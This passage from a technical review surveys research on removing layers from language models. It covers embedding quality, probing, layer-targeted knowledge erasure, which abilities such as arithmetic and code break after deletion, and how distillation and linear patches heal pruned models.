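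The researchers keep the first n × (1 − p) of a model's n layers, rounded down, where p is the fraction to remove. The embedding is a weighted average of the token vectors from the last kept layer. Later tokens get more weight because the causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The truncated model then goes through 1,000 steps of contrastive training. Each training example contains a query, a matching text and non-matching texts, some of them deliberately misleading. Training raises the query's similarity to the matching text relative to the others. The researchers expected this training to heal the model as well, and added no separate healing step.

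The table gives average scores on 15 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which includes retrieval, clustering and rating how similar two sentences are. The intact models went through the same training.

| Model | Layers | Intact score | Light cut | Score | Deep cut | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 65.0 | 7 layers | 63.5 | 27 layers | 58.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 63.2 | 10 layers | 63.1 | 24 layers | 59.0 |
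| Qwen2-7B | 28 | 64.2 | 3 layers | 64.5 | 18 layers | 60.9 |
| Phi-3 (4B) | 32 | 61.8 | 7 layers | 61.7 | 24 layers | 55.5 |

Thennal D K and colleagues chose the two depths by computing the contrastive loss of every layer's output before any training, then cutting at the layer with the lowest loss in each half of the model. They also tried removing fixed fractions of the layers. Llama-3-8B scored 63.1 with half its layers removed, which beats the intact Phi-3 at almost the same number of parameters, and 59.7 with 80% removed. Qwen2-7B's score dropped noticeably at 30%, then stayed at about 61.5 until 60%. Scores fell gradually in all the models, without the sudden collapse seen on MMLU, and fell faster once a model had fewer than about 2 billion parameters left. The number of remaining parameters predicted the score better than the fraction of layers removed.

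Five layers of Llama-3-8B are therefore enough for a usable embedding model, but they may not hold most of the meaning. Contrastive training uses labelled pairs and can teach the model things that its lower layers did not contain. Training a randomly initialised model of the same depth for the same 1,000 steps would show how much of the 58.1 comes from the original training. The scores also have no obvious baseline to subtract, since averaging simple word vectors earns points on many of these tasks because texts about the same topic tend to share words. Light pruning gives stronger evidence, because the score hardly changes and the pruned and full models receive the same contrastive training.

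### Where in the stack is meaning easiest to read?

Researchers can avoid confusing the effects of deep layers with those of further training by scoring each layer's output without changing the model. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) did this on 32 MTEB tasks in *Layer by Layer*. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement was between 2 and 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle. The pattern held for Pythia and Llama 3, for BERT, whose attention also reads later tokens, and for Mamba, which isn't a transformer. Picking the best of many layers after seeing the scores slightly favors the intermediate layers, because some of them will do well by luck, but luck is unlikely to explain an improvement of 16 points.

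Skean and colleagues relate this result to how spread out the token vectors of a prompt are. They measure the spread with an entropy:

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue of the matrix of dot products between the prompt's token vectors, divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. If all the vectors point the same way, one eigenvalue makes up the whole sum and the entropy is 0. Four perpendicular vectors of equal length give an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39. In models that predict the next token, the entropy dips in the middle layers. They argue that these layers make good embeddings because they have discarded low-level noise while keeping enough information.

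Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) later reached a different conclusion about the middle layers in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. They used sets of three sentences to test whether vectors reflect meaning or wording. In one set, the first sentence says a motorcycle is parked inside a building, the second says the same thing in different words, and the third repeats the first except that the motorcycle is outside. A layer passes if its vectors for the two sentences with the same meaning are closer to each other than either is to the vector for the third. If the three distances were in random order, a layer would pass a third of the time.

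In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with vectors averaged over all tokens, the pass rate often dipped in the middle layers and then recovered. Only the later layers separated true paraphrases from lookalikes more reliably. MTEB scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity followed a similar pattern. They rose from the early layers, fell in the middle and recovered near the top, usually peaking in the last few layers but not always in the very last. Clustering and reranking scores did not dip. The dip falls between roughly 40% and 60% of the depth, where entropy is lowest and just begins to rise. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the most compressed layers are not the most meaningful.

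Both studies find that the last layer is often not the best, but they differ on what cutting a model in half would do. One implies that the cut loses nothing, because the middle layers give the best embeddings, while the other implies that it falls at a bad depth, because meaning is hard to read there. The loss curves of Thennal D K and colleagues, which come from four other models, support the second view. Before training, the contrastive loss fell until about layers 5 to 10, rose around layer 15, fell again until layers 22 to 25 and rose at the end. The rise at half depth had little effect after contrastive training, since Llama-3-8B cut to 16 layers lost only 1.9 points. The middle layers therefore either contain the meaning in a form that simple measurements miss or provide what a little training needs to build it. The two studies may also disagree because they used different models and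 measures. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) notes that studies of this kind differ substantially in what they compare across layers.

The three-sentence test also shows that the usual embedding scores are coarse. Two embedding models, built on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 and trained for semantic similarity, passed almost every time when the misleading sentence named a different person or place. They still did poorly when it changed only an attribute or a relation, such as whether a pizza box was open or closed. A truncated model can therefore score well on MTEB while missing distinctions that a reader would notice. Some of the ability to make these distinctions seems to come from the upper layers. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of a model had nearly the same pass rates up to the middle layers, but above them the instruction-tuned version improved faster.

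### What a probe can show

A linear probe for a yes/no property computes w·x + b from the residual stream x at one depth and classifies the text as "yes" if the result is positive. Researchers freeze the model, collect x for labeled texts, fit w and b on some of them and test the probe on the rest. High accuracy means one direction in the vector space separates the two cases.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeats the standard doubt that a probe may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the model's vectors. One check is to train the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those nearly as well, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about what the model represents.

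Even a fair probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, and the second is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. A probe with w = (0, 1) classifies every statement correctly. But if the final step scores its two candidate tokens with the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0), both give the second number zero weight, so it has no effect on the model's output. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing, either. If the property depends on whether the two numbers have the same sign, no linear probe can recover it, but a later feed-forward part could, because it isn't linear.

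Answer correctness is a real case in which a probe reads more than the model expresses. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, fed five models a question followed by a correct or an incorrect answer. They took the vector at the last token, scaled to length 1, and computed for each of 50 questions:

d = h(question, correct answer) − average of h(question, wrong answer)

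The average of these 50 differences gives a direction, and the method picks the candidate answer whose vector has the largest dot product with it. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, choosing by Qwen-2.5-7B's own probabilities gave the right answer 48% of the time, while choosing by the direction gave it 80% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 46% and 59%. A trained linear probe did about as well as the average.

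The paper puts the best depth for reading correctness between 56% and 70% in all five models. It tested only depths from 60% upwards, and the 56% comes from rounding in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, so the results can't show that correctness is harder to read lower down. In that model, the layer chosen on validation questions scored 44.7% on the test, while a layer at 75% of the depth scored 53.2%. The firmer conclusion is that in larger models such as Llama-3.1-8B, correctness is readable before about the last third of the layers, so it would still be readable if those layers were removed.

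The comparison with the model's own probabilities is a little unfair, because only the direction used 50 labelled examples. The direction also transfers poorly to other tests. Directions computed from three different tests were nearly at right angles in most cases, and the one from ARC-Challenge lowered accuracy on HellaSwag by 11 to 27 points in the three models tried. When Armstrong and colleagues used it to choose among five answers that a model had written to each trivia question, accuracy was 35.3%, against 36.0% without it. Perfect choices would have given 46.7%. They attribute this to the difference in format between short given answers and longer written ones. The direction may therefore capture what correct options look like in one kind of test more than correctness in general.

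### Erasing knowledge at different depths

Intervening on a model is a better test of whether it uses information than reading that information from its layers. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, edited one layer at a time to remove a model's knowledge of chemistry while keeping its knowledge of history and law. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on questions from all three subjects in several languages. Then they adjusted the weights of a single layer to move its output on chemistry questions towards a fixed random vector while keeping its output on the other subjects the same. The edit used questions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The table shows accuracy averaged over those languages plus German, French, Hindi and Italian.

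| Edited layer | Chemistry | History and law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 59.1% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 21.9% |
| 9 | 1.3% | 54.7% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 57.3% |
| 30 | 74.0% | 59.1% |

Editing layer 9 or 16 removed the chemistry answers in all seven languages and left most other answers intact. Layer 2 seems to handle the languages themselves, since editing it cut German accuracy on history and law from 58% to 1%. Li and colleagues conclude that middle layers store content in a form shared across the languages, and that deep layers turn it into the words of a particular language.

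The results for the middle layers support the first half of that conclusion. If each language had its own store of chemistry knowledge at that depth, an edit made with three other languages would not have wiped out the subject in Hindi. But the edit probably disrupts the model's whole response to chemistry questions, because scores were near zero, and a model that had only lost its knowledge of chemistry could still get some answers right by guessing among the options.

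The failure at layer 30 doesn't show that the chemistry content is absent from the residual stream at that depth. The model's output depends entirely on the vectors leaving that layer, so if the edit had made them random, the model would have lost the answers. The unchanged scores mean that the edit barely moved the vectors. Another method, which trains the edited layer on the model's final output, also failed there and left chemistry accuracy at 68.9%. Both results are consistent with a layer that passes on content from earlier layers and can do little to remove it. Li and colleagues add that a lens still finds the chemistry answers at intermediate layers after the edit to layer 30, but this would be true whatever the edit did, because editing a layer can't change the output of earlier layers.

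The pattern was weaker in two other models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the chemistry score was 15.8% after editing the chosen middle layer and 33.7% after editing a deep layer. BLOOM-7b1 scored so low on chemistry even after fine-tuning (17% in English) that there was hardly any knowledge to erase.

### Fading or rearranged?

Much of this evidence suggests that meaning weakens towards the output. Training gives a reason to expect this, since the last layers only have to get the next token right. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) demonstrated the effect in small transformers trained on artificial languages. In one language, each input described a coloured shape and the model had to output a label such as "red circle". Early in training, inputs that shared a colour or a shape had similar vectors at the last layer, although nothing in the labels rewarded this. After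 long training in the larger models, the last layer moved towards spacing all the labels equally, with a red circle no closer to a red square than to a blue star. Organisation by label was generally strongest near the output, while similarity of meaning could remain visible in earlier layers. These models went through 800 examples up to 10,000 times, so this is an extreme version of how a language model is trained.

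In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared the vectors of a word used in two senses, such as "bank" for money and for rivers. In GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, the vectors for the two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved partway back together in the late ones, yet the next-token predictions differed most in the final layers. They then used activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of the model into another to see whether the output follows, and found that the differences remaining in the late layers determine the output.

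A small example shows how this is possible. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Suppose later layers add 9 to the first number of both, giving (10, 1) and (10, −1). The cosine similarity rises to 0.98, but the difference between the vectors is unchanged, and a final step that uses the second number can still distinguish them. Normalisation shrinks the difference but doesn't change its sign. A late rise in similarity is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost a distinction. The same problem affects the layer-by-layer embedding scores above, wherever they depend on comparing vectors directly.

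Other results suggest that the late layers still help separate meaning from wording. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) measures how much the similarity between vectors depends on a word's identity rather than its sense. In GPT-2 the influence of word identity fell from 0.735 at the first layer to 0.290 at the last, and much of the fall came in the last two layers. It also declined with depth in Llama-2-13B.

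Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026), in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, studied word order in Greek, where case endings mark who does what, so subject and verb can swap places without changing the meaning. They trained a probe to recognise the usual order on layers 20 to 31 of a Greek version of Llama-3.1-8B, then tested it on earlier layers. It classified 99.3% of the sentences with the unusual order as usual, but also 98.0% of those with the usual order, a pattern that a shifted threshold would produce. But the probe also ranked the sentences worse than chance, which means that the signal had reversed, and its weights changed sign around layer 22. Zacharopoulos and colleagues interpret this as recoding towards the usual order instead of simple loss. They tested one construction in one language, using only four summary statistics of the vectors, such as their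 mean and variance, and did not intervene to test whether the model relies on the change.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the late layers rearrange information about meaning rather than simply losing it. The patching result is the strongest evidence because it is the only one that tests what the output depends on. This implies that a model cut at two thirds or three quarters of its depth still holds most of the information it computed about a text's topic and word senses. It loses the step that uses those distinctions to predict the next token, and probably some of the finer distinctions about attributes and relations, which the upper layers were still sharpening. At half depth the evidence is mixed, and the good scores there come after training.

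### After interior deletion

It is much harder to say whether the layers above a gap still represent meaning. *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (2021) made an early attempt to connect deletion with probing, using three older and smaller models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Removing the bottom six layers damaged RoBERTa and XLNet more than BERT. The paper attributes this to fine-tuned RoBERTa keeping its linguistic knowledge mainly in the lower layers, while BERT also has it higher up. But the probes that located this knowledge were run on complete models, so they show what the deletion removed but not what the remaining layers computed afterward.

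*The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) comes closer in design, since it probes models after pruning. It examines whether a model needs linguistic knowledge to predict well or picks it up only because it has parameters to spare. But the pruning kept the overall architecture, so it created no gap between layers.

*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) does delete interior layers, one at a time, and compares how much the model's output changes on different kinds of sentence. Deleting a layer tended to change the output more for sentences with subordinate clauses than for those with coordinate clauses, and the difference was usually clearer for earlier layers. Other contrasts between sentence types showed no such difference. These results suggest that early layers matter more for complex structure, but the experiment measured only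 the output, not the vectors in the layers after the deleted one.

No study seems to have directly measured semantic representations after interior layers are deleted. There is some reason to expect these representations to survive, because the upper layers only add to the residual stream, so what the lower layers computed about a text can disappear only if a later addition cancels it. It can easily become harder to read, though, because the upper layers compute their updates from an unfamiliar input.

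Researchers could study this question by running the three-sentence test at every layer above the gap in a shortened model, before and after healing. They could compare the pass rates with those of the intact model at the same layers and with the rate just below the gap. If the pass rate dropped after the deletion and healing restored it, that would support Gromov and colleagues' view that the damage lies in the connection between layers. If healing restored question answering but not the pass rate, the shortened model would be representing the text less well than its question-answering scores suggest.

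## Which abilities break when layers are removed?

Healed models predict web text slightly worse with each layer removed, even while their MMLU accuracy stays flat, so some ability other than exam knowledge is presumably getting worse. Gromov and colleagues considered two explanations. Deep layers might contribute little to storing knowledge but a lot to complicated computation, such as reasoning. Or a model might need them whenever it writes many tokens before reaching an answer.

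### Hard computation or long answers?

The second idea is plausible because errors can accumulate over a long answer. If a deletion gave each written token a 0.5% chance of ruining the answer, a 200-token answer would survive about 37% of the time (0.995²⁰⁰), while a one-token answer would survive 99.5% of the time.

Gromov and colleagues tried both ideas on Llama-2-70B, using three tasks that combine length and difficulty in different ways.

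| Task | Does the model write a long answer? | Do they class it as reasoning? | Accuracy as layers go |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | yes | yes | falls from the first deletions |
| HellaSwag | no | yes | falls from the first deletions |
| MMLU with written reasoning | yes | no | stays flat at first |

Accuracy fell on HellaSwag even though the task doesn't require the model to generate text, which adds to the contrast between GSM8K and MMLU described earlier. Gromov and colleagues call the results initial evidence that deep layers are used for complicated computation.

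The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The intact model's MMLU score fell from about 69% to about 43% when the model wrote out its reasoning, leaving it 18 points above guessing instead of 44. A model that gains nothing from written reasoning may lose little when that reasoning gets worse. HellaSwag is also a doubtful test of reasoning, since the model only has to pick the most plausible continuation of a short description.

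Whether a deletion hurts also depends on how researchers choose the layers. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B and saw a similar pattern when they chose layers by cosine similarity. They then tried removing each layer in turn, measured accuracy on the task's own training questions, permanently deleted the layer whose removal reduced accuracy least, and repeated the process on the shortened model. This method kept HellaSwag accuracy above 75% with 22% of the layers removed, compared with 79% for the intact model, and GSM8K accuracy barely fell after two deletions.

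With a quarter of the model removed and no healing, it kept 95% of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU and 86% on HellaSwag when the layers were chosen by accuracy. When they were chosen by cosine similarity, it kept 83% on HellaSwag but only 47% on MMLU, so HellaSwag, supposedly the reasoning test, held up better. HellaSwag accuracy declines gradually, whereas MMLU accuracy holds and then drops sharply, so which task suffers more depends on how much of the model is removed.

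Choosing layers carefully helps less with mathematics once the cut is large. Shrestha and colleagues removed 7 of the 28 layers of Qwen-2.5-7B, choosing each one by its effect on GSM8K training problems. Accuracy on the test problems still fell from 89.4% to 2.1% before any retraining. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.3% to 0.9% after losing 8 of its 32 layers, which they chose by cosine similarity. Accuracy on HellaSwag falls much less when a similar share of layers is removed.

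### One layer at a time

Large cuts damage many abilities at once, so researchers also remove single layers to find out which ability depends on which layer. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) set all the weights of one layer at a time to zero in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A zeroed layer adds nothing to the residual stream, which has the same effect as deleting it. They tested the models on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and the harder MATH500, and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall.

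*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* found that mathematics depended heavily on a few layers, which were layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama (counting from zero). Removing one of them typically lowered accuracy by 60–80%. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the largest drops were 10–30%. The paper's original abstract claims that factual recall has no critical layers. The conference version's abstract claims only that the drops are smaller, which fits the measurements better.

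Even that does not hold for the earliest layers. Removing layer 1 from Qwen, or either of the first two layers from Llama, left the model unable to write coherent text, so the 10–30% range presumably excludes these layers.

In TriviaQA the model writes its answer instead of choosing one, so the modest losses on it are further evidence against the idea that deleting layers damages writing in general. But the answers are short, and Nepal and colleagues counted a response as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it, even if the rest was rambling.

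Mathematics clearly depends on some layers much more than on others. These critical layers are deep in Qwen but near the middle in Llama, so "deep layers do the reasoning" is a poor summary of these results. The same layers were critical in four versions of each model: the pretrained base, one tuned to follow instructions, one distilled from a reasoning model and one trained by reinforcement learning. Nepal and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates the dependence and later training leaves it in place.

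They also removed the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer separately. At Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15, both parts contributed to the loss. At Llama's layer 18, removing the feed-forward part did nearly as much damage as removing the whole layer, while removing attention had little effect.

To explore what sets these layers apart, they sorted the token vectors at each layer into 50 clusters and compared the clusters with those at the first layer. Their measure was normalised mutual information:

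NMI = I(C, D) / ((H(C) + H(D)) / 2)

Here C and D are two ways of sorting the same tokens into clusters, I is the information they share and H is the entropy of each. A value of 1 means identical clusters, and 0 means knowing a token's cluster in one gives no information about its cluster in the other. The value dropped sharply on mathematics problems between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen and between layers 13 and 18 in Llama, the regions that contain the critical layers. It hardly changed on trivia questions.

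Nepal and colleagues suggest that these layers relate different kinds of token, such as numbers and operators, but stress that the analysis is exploratory. It used one long prompt for each task, and the trivia prompt contained less varied tokens. A layer that regroups tokens strongly could also be critical for some other reason.

Shrestha and colleagues ran single-layer deletions on the instruction-tuned versions of both models and on Mistral-7B, with a wider set of written tasks. HumanEval+ is a set of programming tasks in which the model completes a function and the evaluator runs it. The layers whose removal sharply lowered scores on GSM8K and HumanEval+ differed between tasks as well as between models. XSum summaries stayed largely stable except where a deletion damaged the text itself. A few layers seemed dispensable on all of these tasks, including some early ones in Qwen and some deep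 ones in Llama. (The two studies come from overlapping teams, so their agreement about Qwen's layer 23 is not an independent replication.)

Mathematics and programming don't always depend on the same layers. Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing layer 14 of the model OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics instructions and by about 1% on a set of programming instructions. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy on the mathematics set by about 25% and lowered it on the programming set by about 6%. This pattern would not appear if both tasks relied on a single "reasoning" ability located in particular layers.

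### Fluent text, wrong sums

Pruned models sometimes repeat a phrase endlessly or drift into nonsense, which is known as text degeneration. Earlier work attributed the failures in mathematics mainly to this degeneration. Shrestha and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how often four-token sequences recur within a response and how many such sequences a model's responses share. Both measures rise when text becomes repetitive.

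Removing early or late layers often made the text more repetitive, and sometimes removing the same layer also lowered accuracy, as with layer 2 in Qwen. But at the layers where Qwen and Llama lost most of their mathematics and programming ability, the text stayed largely intact. Removing layer 24 from Mistral sharply increased repetition, but task scores held up because the model gave a valid answer and then kept writing. Repetition therefore can't be the main reason mathematics fails when the critical layers are removed.

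The models' written solutions suggest that arithmetic errors are another reason. In one of Nepal and colleagues' examples, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the model has to work out how many hours she needs for 120 pages. Both intact models answered 5. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly calculated that Joy reads 0.4 pages per minute and knew to divide 120 by 0.4, but it got 2,400 instead of 300. It then converted 2,400 minutes into 30 hours instead of 40. Without layer 15, Llama also set up the right steps, but it calculated 20/8 as 4 and 480/60 as 96.

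In both cases the model planned a workable solution but got the arithmetic wrong. These are single examples chosen for illustration, so they don't show how often this happens. One test would be to have the shortened model write the expressions and a calculator evaluate them. If accuracy returned to nearly its original level, arithmetic errors would account for most of the loss.

Shrestha and colleagues instead tested the arithmetic without the word problem. They used 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and examined only the first token of the answer, restricting the output to the digits 0 to 9. They recorded how much the log-probability of the correct digit changed after a deletion and whether that digit was still the most probable.

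The design separates lost arithmetic from lost fluency. The evaluator supplies every earlier token and the model makes only one prediction, so it can't fall into a loop, run out of space or build on its own earlier mistake. Only digits count, so a stray line break can't cause a failure either. A wrong answer must therefore reflect damage already present in a single pass through the layers.

Accuracy is the more informative of the two measurements because it drops only when another digit becomes more probable than the correct one. A deletion can lower the probability of every digit without changing which one ranks first, as with the answer letters on MMLU.

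In Llama, both measurements fell substantially when Shrestha and colleagues removed layers near the middle, the same region where removing single layers lowered GSM8K scores. They conclude that many of the model's errors on word problems come directly from impaired arithmetic. When they removed a quarter of the layers from models of three families, average accuracy on these questions dropped to 29%, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten digits.

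This conclusion is limited because the test requires the model to perform two operations without writing down the intermediate result. In a written solution, it could record that 7 + 5 is 12 before subtracting. Even the intact Llama got only about 60% right. Deleting layers might therefore damage the ability to chain two operations within one pass more than the ability to perform either one. Testing the models on single-step questions would distinguish between these effects.

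Programming shows a similar loss of precision. Since the evaluator runs the code, Shrestha and colleagues could sort the failures by error message. Without layer 23, Qwen produced many more programs with unbalanced brackets. In one example, a model had to write a program that counts how many elements of a list must change for it to read the same in both directions. Its program correctly compared each element with its mirror image and counted the mismatches, but it closed a square bracket with a round one and could not run.

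Some of Mistral's failures were even more superficial. The model wrote malformed markers around its code, which can prevent the evaluator from reading the program. The programming score after deletion can therefore be low partly because programs that would have worked were counted as failures.

### Six abilities in small models

Dhoka and colleagues measured a wider range of abilities in four instruction-tuned models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They removed 12.5% to 25% of each model's layers, chosen by Block Influence. They varied the percentage between models because they wanted to damage each ability without destroying it. In a trial on Llama-3.2-1B, removing 4 of 16 layers left five of the six abilities at chance level, so they removed only 2.

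The table shows the share of each score that survived before any healing. The figures for refusal and knowledge are corrected for guessing.

| Ability | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Structured output | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Instruction following | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
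| Refusing unsafe requests, answering harmless ones | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | −0.05 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.09 |

Function calling means writing a command that names the right software function and gives it the right arguments. Structured output means filling in a given template in JSON, a data format with nested brackets and quoted names. Most failures in Llama and Qwen were errors in the form of the output. After the cut, Llama produced readable JSON for 10% of the structured-output prompts and readable function calls for 6% of the function-calling prompts. Qwen's rates were 16% and 0%. The near-zero scores therefore don't show whether the models could still tell which function a request needed.

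Some of this damage appears after removing only a few layers. Removing 4 of Qwen's 28 layers reduced function calling to 0.00 and mathematics to 0.01. After losing a single layer, Llama kept only 0.35 of its mathematics ability but at least 0.75 of every other ability.

The shortened models also refused fewer of the unsafe requests, between 29% and 51% compared with 66% to 97% for the intact models. Dhoka and colleagues detected refusals by searching the start of each response for 27 phrases, so a garbled response counts as compliance. The lower rates therefore don't mean that the models gave useful answers to the requests they no longer refused.

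To compare the order in which abilities broke, Dhoka and colleagues ranked the six abilities within each model, from most to least damaged, and computed Kendall's W:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m = 4 is the number of rankings and n = 6 is the number of abilities. Each ability's total is the sum of its ranks across the models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. W is 1 if the order of abilities is the same for all the models, and 0 if every ability has the same total.

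With uncorrected scores, W is 0.92, which suggests that the models break in almost the same order. With corrected scores, the totals are 6.5 for function calling, 8.5 for mathematics, 13 for structured output, 15 for knowledge, 20 for refusal and 21 for instruction following. Their average is 14, S is 173.5, and W falls to 0.62. Much of the apparent agreement came from the two tests on which guessing earns points, because these looked robust in every model.

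The correction also removes an apparent advantage of multiple choice. Knowledge is the only one of the six abilities that Dhoka and colleagues measured by likelihood scoring, and in the uncorrected results it ties with refusal as the most robust. In the corrected totals it ranks below both refusal and instruction following, which require the models to generate text. This change in ranking is uncertain because two of the models scored only slightly above chance on knowledge before any layers were removed, and each score has a margin of error of about 0.1. The low scores for function calling and mathematics are much more certain, although all four models are small and Dhoka and colleagues used only one method to choose which layers to remove.

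### Does comprehension survive while generation fails?

The distinction between comprehension and generation only partly explains which abilities break. Song and colleagues found that models did worse after deletion when they had to write an answer than when they had to choose one. In the word problems and the faulty program, the models likewise worked out what to do before making a mistake. But accuracy fell sharply on the arithmetic questions, which require only one token, and after losing a single layer, the models could usually still write correct trivia answers and reasonable summaries.

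Summarisation becomes less reliable as more layers are removed. Men and colleagues had already found that one model's XSum score fell almost to zero after they removed about a quarter of its parameters. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of Mistral's layers and retrained it in ten different ways. None of the ten versions kept more than 11% of the original XSum score, although one kept 88% of the original score on a set of programming tasks. Llama-3.1-8B kept between 3% and 86% of its XSum score, depending on which layers were removed and how it was retrained. Mistral's tendency to keep writing after a valid answer might explain its low scores, because a good one-sentence summary followed by unrelated text matches the reference poorly.

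How much error a task tolerates explains more of the pattern than whether the model has to write. A summary can be worded in many ways, but one wrong digit or bracket ruins a solution or a program. Errors also compound when a task has several exact steps. A model that gets each of five steps right 98% of the time solves the whole problem 90% of the time. If deleting layers lowers the success rate per step to 70%, the model solves only 17% of problems. A moderate loss of arithmetic accuracy can therefore look like a collapse of reasoning on GSM8K.

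Tolerance can't be the whole explanation, because trivia questions also have one right answer, and removing the layers that matter most for mathematics harms performance on them much less. The number of steps may explain part of the difference, but performance also drops on the arithmetic questions, which need only a single token. More likely, certain layers carry out operations that the model has to perform for each new problem, such as combining two numbers or keeping track of an open bracket, and the remaining layers can't easily take over. Recalling a fact seems to depend less on any single layer.

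This describes the damage better than a divide between comprehension and generation, but whether comprehension survives is still largely untested. The evidence that it does consists of a few sample solutions, summaries written by models that had lost one layer, and multiple-choice scores. None of Dhoka and colleagues' six tests measures reading directly, and a model that can't write valid JSON may or may not have understood the request.

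## Can further training restore what deletion removed?

Further training, known as healing, restores most of a shortened model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but less of its ability to write correct mathematics and code. After losing a quarter of its layers and being healed, Llama-3.1-8B kept about 90% of its original scores on multiple-choice tests and 63% on tests that require written answers. The amount of recovery depends on the training text, the amount of training and which weights can change.

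### How the healing methods work

The simplest method is continued pretraining, which trains the shortened model on ordinary text and adjusts all its weights to make each actual next token more probable. Training with low-rank adapters, as Gromov and colleagues did in their QLoRA healing, uses the same text and loss but trains only small added matrices.

Distillation gives the shortened model a richer target. Both models read the same text, and at each position the intact model gives token i the probability pᵢ while the shortened one gives it qᵢ. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

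KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is". The intact model assigns a probability of 80% to Canberra, 15% to Sydney and 5% to everything else, while the shortened model assigns 50%, 30% and 20%. Treating "everything else" as one token, the divergence is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.15 log 0.5 + 0.05 log 0.25, or about 0.20. It is 0 only when the two models' probabilities match. In ordinary training, the shortened model would learn only that the next word was Canberra. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) recommends using the distillation loss alone and, after a large cut in depth, also training the shortened model to match the intact model's intermediate vectors.

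Shrestha and colleagues use a method related to distillation that needs less compute. They replace the answers in a public collection of prompts with ones written by the intact model, then train the shortened model on the result with QLoRA. Because this training uses only the intact model's text and not its probabilities, the two models never have to run at the same time.

A linear patch needs no gradient training at all. Bahri, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-LLM*, run the intact model once on 256 samples of web text. For each layer they plan to delete, they record the vector x that enters it and the update f(x) that it adds. They then find the matrix A and the vector b that minimise

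Σ |xA + b − f(x)|² + λ(|A|² + |b|²)

where the sum runs over all recorded tokens and the constant λ discourages very large numbers. This is ridge regression, and its exact solution takes one line:

X = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ HᵀΔ

Each row of H is one token's x followed by a 1. Δ contains the matching updates, and X is A with b added as a bottom row. In the shortened model, the patch replaces the deleted layer, so the residual equation becomes x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + x(ℓ)A + b.

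### What a linear patch can replace

Suppose a toy layer takes a single number and adds 0.3 to an input of 1, 0.5 to an input of 2 and 0.7 to an input of 3. With λ set to zero, the patch reproduces this layer exactly using A = 0.2 and b = 0.1. But if the layer adds 0.9 to an input of 2 when an earlier word is "not", and 0.1 otherwise, the patch can't reproduce it. The patch receives only the token's own vector, so it has to add the same amount in both cases and can't replace attention.

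Further training still recovers a lot of accuracy on some models. Bahri and colleagues removed the deepest layers except the last one, then trained adapters on 10,000 samples of web text, each at most 512 tokens long. The table shows average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests, on which guessing scores about 36%.

| Model | No healing | Patch | Adapters | Both | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
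| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3 | 59.1 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 71.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 49.3 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 56.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 43.7 | 45.7 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 59.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 53.5 | 53.0 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 66.8 |

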